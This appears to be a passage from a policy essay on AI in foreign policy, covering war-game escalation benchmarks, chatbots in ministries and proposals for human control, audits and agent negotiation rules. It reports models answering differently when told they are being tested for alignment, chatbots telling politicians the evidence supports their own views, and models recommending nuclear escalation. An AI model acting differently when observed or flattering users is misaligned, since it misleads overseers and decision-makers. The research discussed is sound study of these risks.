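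An earlier test, the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, found a different pattern. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, built both benchmarks with the company Scale AI. WBHM reports that, of the eight older models tested, GPT-4o and Claude recommended force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while Llama, Qwen2 and Gemini favoured escalation far more often, in up to 45%. The models tended to give more aggressive advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China. In the newer benchmark, by contrast, the United States had the lowest rate of nuclear recommendations and France was about level with Russia. Both the questions and the models had changed, so it isn't clear which caused the difference. A foreign ministry would need to test its own model on its own country's problems.

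Small changes in wording also affected the recommendations, though less than the country did. Adding a statement that the state's survival was in danger and that a large nuclear strike was a possible response raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and didn't significantly lower it for any. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

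Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. The alternatives they proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. Scale AI says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that AI shouldn't make nuclear decisions, but a model can influence one by helping to write the options.

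### Models and students in the same exercises

Unlike the studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on the same tasks. It used four exercises that American universities had already run with graduate students, on the Middle East, the Arctic, Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. The students worked in groups, each representing a government or organisation, and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The six models received the same briefings and options.

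In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of decisions. In the second, they did so in 16% to 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had no second round.

Both the models and the students, who were in the middle of the range, chose more severe actions in the second round. In their explanations, the models mostly emphasised stability, co-ordination and reducing risk. On economic questions, though, Claude, Mistral and Qwen leaned more towards sanctions and supply-chain restrictions than the students did. A minister therefore shouldn't assume that a recommendation is mild just because the reasons for it sound cooperative.

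Agreement with students doesn't show whether a decision was good. The students also weren't experienced diplomats, and their choices had no consequences outside the classroom.

### One sentence that changes the answer

If a foreign ministry tests a model before using it, the model may answer differently because it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a war. These included newer models than Payne tested, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each scenario set the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either high or low.

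Half of the time, the question began with an extra sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the models' average willingness to start a war from about 21 to 7. Willingness fell in all 20 models, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from about 27 to almost zero.

The reasons behind the answers also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. Most of the change came from giving less weight to success and public support, so it doesn't show that the models generally gave more weight to civilian lives.

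Chupilkin doesn't conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and a real safety test would usually be less obvious than that sentence. Still, a ministry that tells a model it is being tested could approve the model based on answers that officials won't get in ordinary use. A better test would ask the same questions with and without any mention of testing.

### Do the games cause the escalation?

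In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that test results reflect how researchers design their games. The two analysts, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. They let the players set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

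League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's players, theirs had no fixed list of moves and no assigned goal, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. Others blame the models' training data, which they say contains far more writing about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model to separate these explanations.

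If goals do cause the escalation, that would be only partly reassuring, because a foreign ministry that asks for advice usually has a goal, such as resolving a dispute on its own terms. The danger would then depend heavily on who writes the instructions and whether they mention any limits.

Players also have less to lose in a game than in a real crisis. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and that models may lack such fear. But people who play war games don't face real consequences either, and League and Dawson note that games give human players a strong bias towards action. Both people and models may therefore escalate more often in games than they would in a real crisis.

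Human leaders also escalate, so a model that sometimes recommends escalation could still give better advice than a minister's staff. A model's score can't show which would advise better unless experts answer the same questions. A low escalation score doesn't necessarily mean good advice. Stefan Heumann, a German technology policy expert, told WBHM that the 1938 Munich agreement, which gave part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany, looked like de-escalation at the time but led to catastrophe.

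Language models can also follow familiar history when it doesn't fit a new crisis. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic war games in which the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Running the same model a thousand times wouldn't correct this tendency, because every copy has it.

The tests are weak evidence that language models are generally more warlike than people, but much better evidence that a model's advice depends on details of the question that a leader might never see.

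### Chatbots in officials' daily work

A model's role is obvious in a crisis simulation but can be hard to see in a ministry. Marsh (2026), in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, tried to find out what officials ask chatbots. He leads technology research at AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in automated decisions. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had told a newspaper that he often used chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he hadn't used chatbots in his role as minister. Britain released seven questions that its technology secretary had put to ChatGPT, but rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

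AlgorithmWatch also ran small tests with prompts like those officials might write. In one, a chatbot had to help two German politicians prepare for a hearing on AI regulation and say what the evidence best supported. It told a centre-left politician's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and a centre-right politician's office that the evidence favoured caution. It expressed medium confidence both times.

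Marsh attributes this to changing the politician. But the two emails also described opposite worries about regulation, so the chatbot may have been responding to those instead of the names. Either way, each politician would have received an "evidence-based" assessment that agreed with what they already thought. Marsh says this didn't happen every time, and there were too few tests to show how often it does.

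In another test, a chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university institute, and 0.58 when the same words came from a group known for opposing nuclear power. A human reader might find the argument more persuasive if even an opponent accepted it. An official who checked the chatbot's facts wouldn't notice that it had judged the argument partly by its source.

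Marsh's most striking example is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Some very poor countries faced high tariffs even though they bought few American products. Observers worked out that the formula was roughly America's trade deficit with a country divided by its imports from that country, then halved. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits, but warned that it was simplistic and risky.

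Those facts don't show where the administration got its formula. Marsh suspects that officials took it from a chatbot but calls the example "admittedly unprovable". An official could have thought of such a simple formula without help, or the officials and the chatbots could have drawn on the same older ideas about trade. Only drafts, chat records or testimony from the people involved could settle the question.

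### What a leader would see

In Payne's tests, the models could have made a concession on any turn but never did. If a model with the same tendency wrote a minister's shortlist of options, the list might never include an offer of talks.

The prompt could also affect the advice without the minister knowing, since the minister would probably read only the recommendation. Suppose an aide tells the model that a reply is due by noon, only because the minister has a meeting then. If deadlines affect advice as they seemed to affect Payne's games, the model may recommend something harsher than it would have without the deadline.

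For about a quarter of the crisis questions in the benchmark, five attempts were enough to get both nuclear and non-nuclear advice from the same model. An official who wanted a tougher policy could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show the minister only that answer. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, lists "decision laundering" among the dangers of war games that use language models, and argues that no such game should inform policy unless somebody can audit the case for its safety.

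A leader could mislead himself in the same way. If he tells a chatbot that a neighbour is preparing to attack and asks it to assess the evidence, it may repeat his suspicion as if it were an independent assessment. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

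No one knows how often any of this would change a decision. People don't always adopt what an AI recommends, and in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment most kept their first answer. A leader also hears from ministers, generals and allies, who may notice a missing option. But they may have used the same model. If the foreign minister, defence minister and head of intelligence each bring a paper recommending sanctions, their agreement will look reassuring to the leader, who may not know that the same chatbot helped write all three papers.

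## What could keep foreign policy decisions in human hands?

If the same chatbot helped three ministers write their papers for a leader, the leader needs to know this before acting on them. A benefits office that discovers a comparable problem can re-examine a sample of files and repay the families it wronged. A foreign ministry can correct much less afterwards, so proposals for keeping people in charge of foreign policy focus on the period before a decision takes effect.

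### Why safeguards from public services transfer badly

Each safeguard for a benefit claim depends on a condition that foreign policy usually lacks:

| Safeguard for a benefit claim | What it depends on | The problem in foreign policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The family can appeal | The family learns of the decision and can force a review | The people affected often live abroad and may never learn who decided or why |
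| Payments continue until the appeal ends | The office can delay the effect of its decision | A threat takes effect when the other government hears it |
| Auditors re-examine a random sample | The office has thousands of similar cases and mostly agreed answers | A ministry has a few crises, each different, with disputed answers |
| The office publishes its agent's instructions for comment | The readers want better decisions | The readers include rival governments |
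| Caseworkers get enough time for each file | Cases can wait | The other side may set the deadline |

Opponents also deceive. Some claimants lie about their wages, but a rival government has an intelligence service to help it. It can move troops only so that satellites photograph them, or leak a false negotiating position where an AI agent is likely to find it, so giving the agent more documents may make its assessment worse.

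Pozniak and Sania (2026) add in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that people disagree about what counts as success. A government may want security, trade, international legitimacy and its own re-election at the same time. A ceasefire that stops the shelling but leaves a village under occupation is a success by some measures but not others. Pozniak and Sania therefore call defining success "partly a political act". A ministry that tells an agent to minimise deaths over the next month has already made part of the minister's decision by choosing that goal.

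The contrast has exceptions. Visa applications and passport renewals resemble benefit claims, and the same safeguards can protect applicants. Some public service decisions, such as taking a child into care, also do harm that nobody can fully undo.

### Twelve papers out of 79,954

Pozniak and Sania, of Harvard's Belfer Center, screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026 to find out how much published research evaluates AI for foreign policy. Most of the records were titles and abstracts of papers on AI and its governance. A keyword search picked out candidates, and a language model classified 1,370 records, including 500 that the search had rejected. After checking the results by hand, they counted 12 relevant papers, or 0.015% of the records. Seven of these test AI in strategy games such as *Diplomacy* and *Civilization*.

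The percentage means little, since most AI research has nothing to do with governments. Even the count of 12 is probably too low, because it leaves out the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which Pozniak and Sania themselves cite, and governments may have run classified tests. However, at least two of the remaining five papers, which they class as direct evaluations of real-world statecraft, are crisis simulations. So the published research contains very little about how AI changes the work of an actual foreign ministry, even though tens of thousands of American diplomats and officials already use a chatbot.

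### Five tasks in a ceasefire negotiation

Pozniak and Sania propose dividing foreign policy work into bounded tasks that researchers can test separately, rather than giving a model a general score for diplomacy. Under their proposal, responsibility for what happens next returns to a person after each task.

Suppose a foreign ministry is mediating between a northern state and its southern neighbour, which are fighting over a valley. A local militia that obeys neither government holds the only bridge.

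| Task | What the agent produces | What a test could check | What the person decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping actors | A list of the parties, their aims and their limits | Sources, marked uncertainty, missing actors | Who has to be at the talks |
| Detecting escalation | A warning that southern artillery is moving | How often such warnings prove right | What the movement means |
| Generating options | A menu of proposals | Legality, trade-offs, peaceful alternatives | Which proposal to make, or a new one |
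| Reviewing drafts | A list of unclear clauses and obligations | Accurate citations, obligations it missed | Which clauses to change |
| Monitoring the agreement | A record of reported violations | Consistency over time, handling of conflicting sources | Whether to accuse anyone |

The agent's map covers both governments and their arms suppliers but omits the militia, which rarely appears in official documents. A desk officer who once served in the region adds it. If she didn't, the mistake would spread much as the permit agent's wrong category did. The agent would attribute the militia's shelling to the southern army, and its options would concern only the two governments, so the ceasefire text wouldn't bind the militia. After the first attack from the bridge, the monitoring record would show a southern violation, and the north might resume the war.

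Everyone who took over along the way would have seen work consistent with the map. Returning responsibility to a person therefore helps only if that person has information from a source other than the map. Pozniak and Sania want the map tested for omissions, but testers can look only for actors they have thought of.

Another reason the escalation warning is difficult to test is that a ministry may collect only ten such warnings in several years. If the agent puts the chance of an attack at 70% each time, about seven of the ten should be followed by an attack, but anything from five to nine would be unsurprising. An analyst also has to judge whether the south moved its artillery to be seen, because it wanted better terms.

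Even when an agent only reviews the draft, it should flag vague phrases and let the envoy decide whether to change them. Suppose the agent points out that the text requires withdrawal "from positions in the valley" without specifying whether that means all of them. A careful lawyer would want to fix this, but the vague phrase may be the only wording that both sides will sign. UN Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied", and governments still argue about whether this meant all of them. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who strongly favours agents, includes knowing when ambiguity helps a negotiation among the judgements that should stay with diplomats.

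Dividing the work into tasks gives researchers something to measure and means each handover has a named person. Some of the tasks also suit AI well. In Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), the former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos recalls negotiating a recommendation on AI ethics among 193 countries, with 55,000 comments to process. She thought AI could have mapped the countries' positions.

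But an agent that passes all five tests could still contribute to a bad agreement, because the tests don't cover how the parts fit together. Past negotiations also make poor test cases, since a model's training data may include their outcomes. Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing officials alone, the model alone and the two together. *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, published by fp21, a group that wants to reform American foreign policy institutions, cites a 2024 review of many experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination was weak at making decisions and good at creating content. If this holds for diplomacy, agents will help more with drafting than with choosing between proposals.

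A ministry in a hurry would also be tempted to let the agent run all five tasks together, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from carrying work from one step to the next.

### Decisions that only people may take

Governments have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. Their commitments differ in what they require people to control:

| Commitment | What people must control | Status |
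| --- | --- | --- |
| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A political statement |
| French and British policy | Actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions | National policy |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | The steps that carry out a president's decision | A statement of policy in law |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding |
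| US-China understanding, November 2026 | Major military actions | Announced without details |

The best-known commitment is the American and Chinese pledge to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of resolution 80/23, quotes it alongside the French and British policy, which is considerably stronger because it also covers "informing" the decision. A president who personally orders a nuclear strike because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles would still satisfy the American and Chinese pledge.

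In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, which the system didn't take into account. An officer whose only other source was a second AI system reading data from the same satellites would have had much less reason to doubt the warning.

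American law on keeping these decisions in human hands is fairly weak. In 2023 members of Congress, including Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, proposed banning the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control. The bill died when that Congress ended. The defence act for 2025 instead made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. A policy statement guides officials but is harder to enforce than a spending ban.

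The text of the UN resolution goes further. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command and communications system, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies for putting this into practice. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

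The states that voted against the resolution did not necessarily support automated launches. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for these systems, and Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. RSIS suggests they also wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for its 2026 session.

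Traditional arms control weakened in 2026 when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published in November by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, finds that governments readily reject letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself but haven't formally committed to ruling it out. It still describes AI as one of the more promising subjects for nuclear agreements, because governments are already worried about it.

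US lawmakers Lieu and Markey asked President Trump to seek a Chinese commitment to human control of nuclear launches (The Hitavada, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*, 2026). Shortly afterwards, in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

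"Involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who approves an AI system's plan within seconds is still involved. But the November understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons, and it could become important if the two governments define "major" and specify what the person involved must be able to do.

Other states can't easily check any of these promises. Satellites can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether software wrote the president's list of options, and a government could change the software after an inspection. The promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons is fairly believable anyway, because few leaders want to give up that decision, but for the same reason it changes little. The pledges also don't specify which people should be in control. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so keeping the decision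 in human hands may mean leaving it to one person.

A parliament could legally require people to make other decisions, such as whether to use force, impose sanctions, recognise a new state or end diplomatic relations. These are easy to identify because they require a formal act. Threats would be harder to cover. A routine message about a naval exercise can sound like a threat to the government that receives it, and officials can't review every message as a possible threat. Even a complete list would let AI agents gather the facts and write the options for each decision on it.

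### Separate models and human dissent

Officials could ask models from several companies the same question. This would have shown the leader with three matching papers whether the recommendation depended on one chatbot. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could cause the same failure in several ministries and allied governments at once. They add that classified use makes it hard to find out how many rely on the same models.

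How much a second or third model helps depends on whether the models make separate mistakes. Suppose each of three models leaves an offer of talks off its list in 20% of crises. If their omissions are independent, all three leave it out in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of crises. But suppose something they have in common, such as similar training data, makes all three omit it in 10% of crises, and each model also omits it independently in about 11% of the rest. Each model still omits talks in 20% of crises overall, but all three now do so together in about 10%, more than twelve times as often as when their omissions were independent. Adding a fourth or tenth model would hardly reduce that figure.

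Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to share some omissions, though nobody knows how many in diplomatic advice. Consulting several models also makes it easier for an official to pass on only the toughest answer, so the minister should see all the answers and the instructions the models were given.

Having more than one AI supplier is useful even if the advice is no better. Pozniak and Sania note that connected data systems can make a ministry dependent on its supplier and unable to leave. A ministry that regularly uses a second system can stop using the first when it finds a fault. Independence is harder for smaller countries to achieve. Most leading models come from the United States or China, and a small country preparing for trade talks with one of them may have to rely on a model from the country it is negotiating with. If it ran an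 open model on its own servers, the supplier couldn't switch the model off or read the questions, but any bias from training would remain.

Pérez-Hernández fears that if every delegation uses similar tools, their perspectives will converge and negotiations will suffer. fp21 worries instead that American and Chinese diplomats will consult models with conflicting biases. Both dangers are plausible, because a mistake shared by their models could lead two governments to agree on something that doesn't work, and conflicting models could keep them from agreeing at all.

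People who know things the models don't are a better check on an AI agent than another model. A ministry could name one official to argue against the agent's preferred option before the minister sees a recommendation, and give that official the original cables instead of the agent's summary. The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, through which staff can send objections to its leaders. In July 2021, 23 embassy staff in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Kabul fell a month later, before the last troops had gone, and the warning did not prevent a chaotic evacuation.

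Dissent also requires experienced staff. fp21 points out that the career experts best able to catch an AI system's mistakes may be the first people a ministry decides it can do without. If the agent that drew the map had replaced the desk officer who knew about the militia, nobody would have corrected the map.

### Letting outsiders look in secret

Since the people affected can't appeal, somebody else has to check whether officials really control these decisions. Democracies already have ways to supervise secret policy. The US president must approve any CIA covert operation abroad in writing and report it to the congressional intelligence committees. In exceptional cases, the president can limit the report to eight congressional leaders.

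A legislature could require similar reports about AI in foreign policy. A ministry would have to tell a committee which tasks its agents perform, which companies supply them, who takes over after each task, and what has gone wrong. Members who know about the agents would then have a reason to ask whether a particular list of options came from one.

Official use would need a careful definition, because a ministry can deny that its minister uses chatbots in his official role, as Germany's digital ministry did. A reporting duty should therefore cover any use that contributes to official work, on any account or device. Committees would still depend on what the ministry told them, and members couldn't warn voters about what they learned in secret.

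Independent audits could check what the ministry reports. Pozniak and Sania propose secure facilities where outside experts test a system on invented crises, so the experts don't need to see real secrets. Pozniak and Sania think auditors should examine how a diplomatic decision was made instead of its outcome, because the outcome may take years to appear and may have many other causes.

An auditor could, for example, run the agent on one invented crisis a hundred times with a deadline and a hundred times without. If an offer of talks appears in 90 of the agent's lists of options without the deadline and 50 with it, the ministry learns that the deadline makes its agent less likely to suggest talks. The auditor doesn't have to know whether talks would have succeeded. The ministry's own records could then show whether officials under a deadline usually add the missing option. The auditor would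 have to repeat the tests when suppliers update their models.

Secrecy limits this arrangement too. A list of the agent's weaknesses would be valuable to a rival, so only a few people with security clearance could see it. If the ministry chooses those people and can withdraw their access, they have a reason not to upset it. An auditor who reports to the legislature would be more independent. The government could also publish some totals without much risk, such as how many systems it audited and how many it suspended.

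Ministries should keep the agents' instructions and answers as state records so that historians can eventually read them. Historians will read them too late to help the people living through a crisis, but an official who expects others to read the record has a reason to be careful.

### When agents negotiate with agents

Diplomats can already rehearse negotiations with agents. Pérez-Hernández describes a simulation in which agents trained on delegations' past positions and votes respond to a draft before anyone proposes it. Two governments could go further and let their agents exchange proposals directly. A tariff agreement with thousands of product lines would be a natural place to start.

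Companies can be held to what their software tells customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. States have more protection when they conclude treaties, because under the Vienna Convention an act by somebody without proper authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

But a state can be bound without a treaty. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. In 1933 an international court held that this spoken assurance bound Norway. If an AI agent sends a similar assurance from a foreign minister's account, the other government can reasonably believe that the minister wrote it. The two governments could then dispute whether the assurance is binding.

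Some rules follow fairly directly from treaty law and ordinary diplomatic practice, although no treaty yet sets them for agents:

1. Each government tells the other which officials can bind it, and that no agent can.
2. Agents identify themselves as agents in every message.
3. A proposal lapses unless an authorised person confirms it in writing. Silence never counts as consent.
4. Both sides keep the full exchange, and each names a person who can stop it at any time.

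These rules would prevent accidental commitments, but even a non-binding offer can do harm by revealing what a government would accept. Suppose the southern government in the ceasefire talks is secretly willing to accept a buffer zone as narrow as 4 kilometres. The northern agent knows only that the minimum is one of 40 possible widths, from half a kilometre to 20 kilometres in half-kilometre steps. If the southern agent truthfully answers whether it could accept a given width, each answer can rule out about half of the remaining widths, so six answers are enough to find the minimum. A human negotiator would probably notice the pattern by the third question. A sensible ministry wouldn't tell its agent the minimum, and would have a person answer any question about a width close to it.

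A ministry might also let its agent make a threat to see how the other side reacts, then blame a malfunction. A rule that states are politically responsible for everything their agents send would make this tactic less attractive and make ministries more careful about what they allow.

### The fear of being slower

All of these arrangements take time, and a government that adopts them may fear losing to one that doesn't. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) describes agents spreading amid commercial and military races to adopt them, but adds that many real uses are still experimental. The fear is partly justified because the first usable draft in many negotiations becomes the basis for the rest of the talks, so a delegation whose agent writes one overnight has an advantage.

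Strict limits on agents might also hurt the weakest states most. Pérez-Hernández estimates that three diplomats with well-configured agents could do work that used to need fifteen, though he gives no measurements. If he is right, a country that can't afford fifteen diplomats may gain influence from agents, while a large ministry would mainly save money.

However, a government can analyse quickly and still take time to decide. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. On the first day, most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. He turned out to need the time that an AI agent would have saved by supplying a complete strike plan within an hour. Perry World House argues that armed forces gain more from fitting a technology into their training and routines, which takes years, than from having it first. A short delay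 for review therefore probably does less harm than governments fear.

Whether rival states can agree to slow the delegation of decisions to AI agents depends on what each prefers. If both would rather have people decide as long as the other does the same, a public promise may be enough, because neither gains by breaking it. Nuclear launch decisions are probably like this. If each would gain from delegating more whatever the other does, a promise needs inspections, and software is very difficult to inspect. Drafting and intelligence analysis seem closer to this second case, so agreements to limit the use of agents for them are unlikely to last.

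Some people hope that agents will make war less likely. Governments have often misread each other, and an agent that has read every speech and tracked every military exercise might tell a minister that an alarming troop movement happens every spring. The Belfer Center's 2024 essay *AI Agents in Diplomacy* imagines ministries practising on digital copies of rival leaders. It argues that better understanding could bring stability, but that leaders who know others are modelling them may hide information, send false signals or accept short-term losses to stay unpredictable.

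So the benefit depends on whether the evidence stays reliable once a rival knows that an agent is reading it. A government can fake a speech or a leaked memo much more easily than the movement of an entire army, so agents should be more useful for judging a rival's capabilities than its intentions. A digital copy of a rival leader is the riskiest kind of agent, because it would answer questions about intentions fluently even where its makers had little evidence. A minister who had rehearsed with it for weeks might trust it over an ambassador who had met the real leader.
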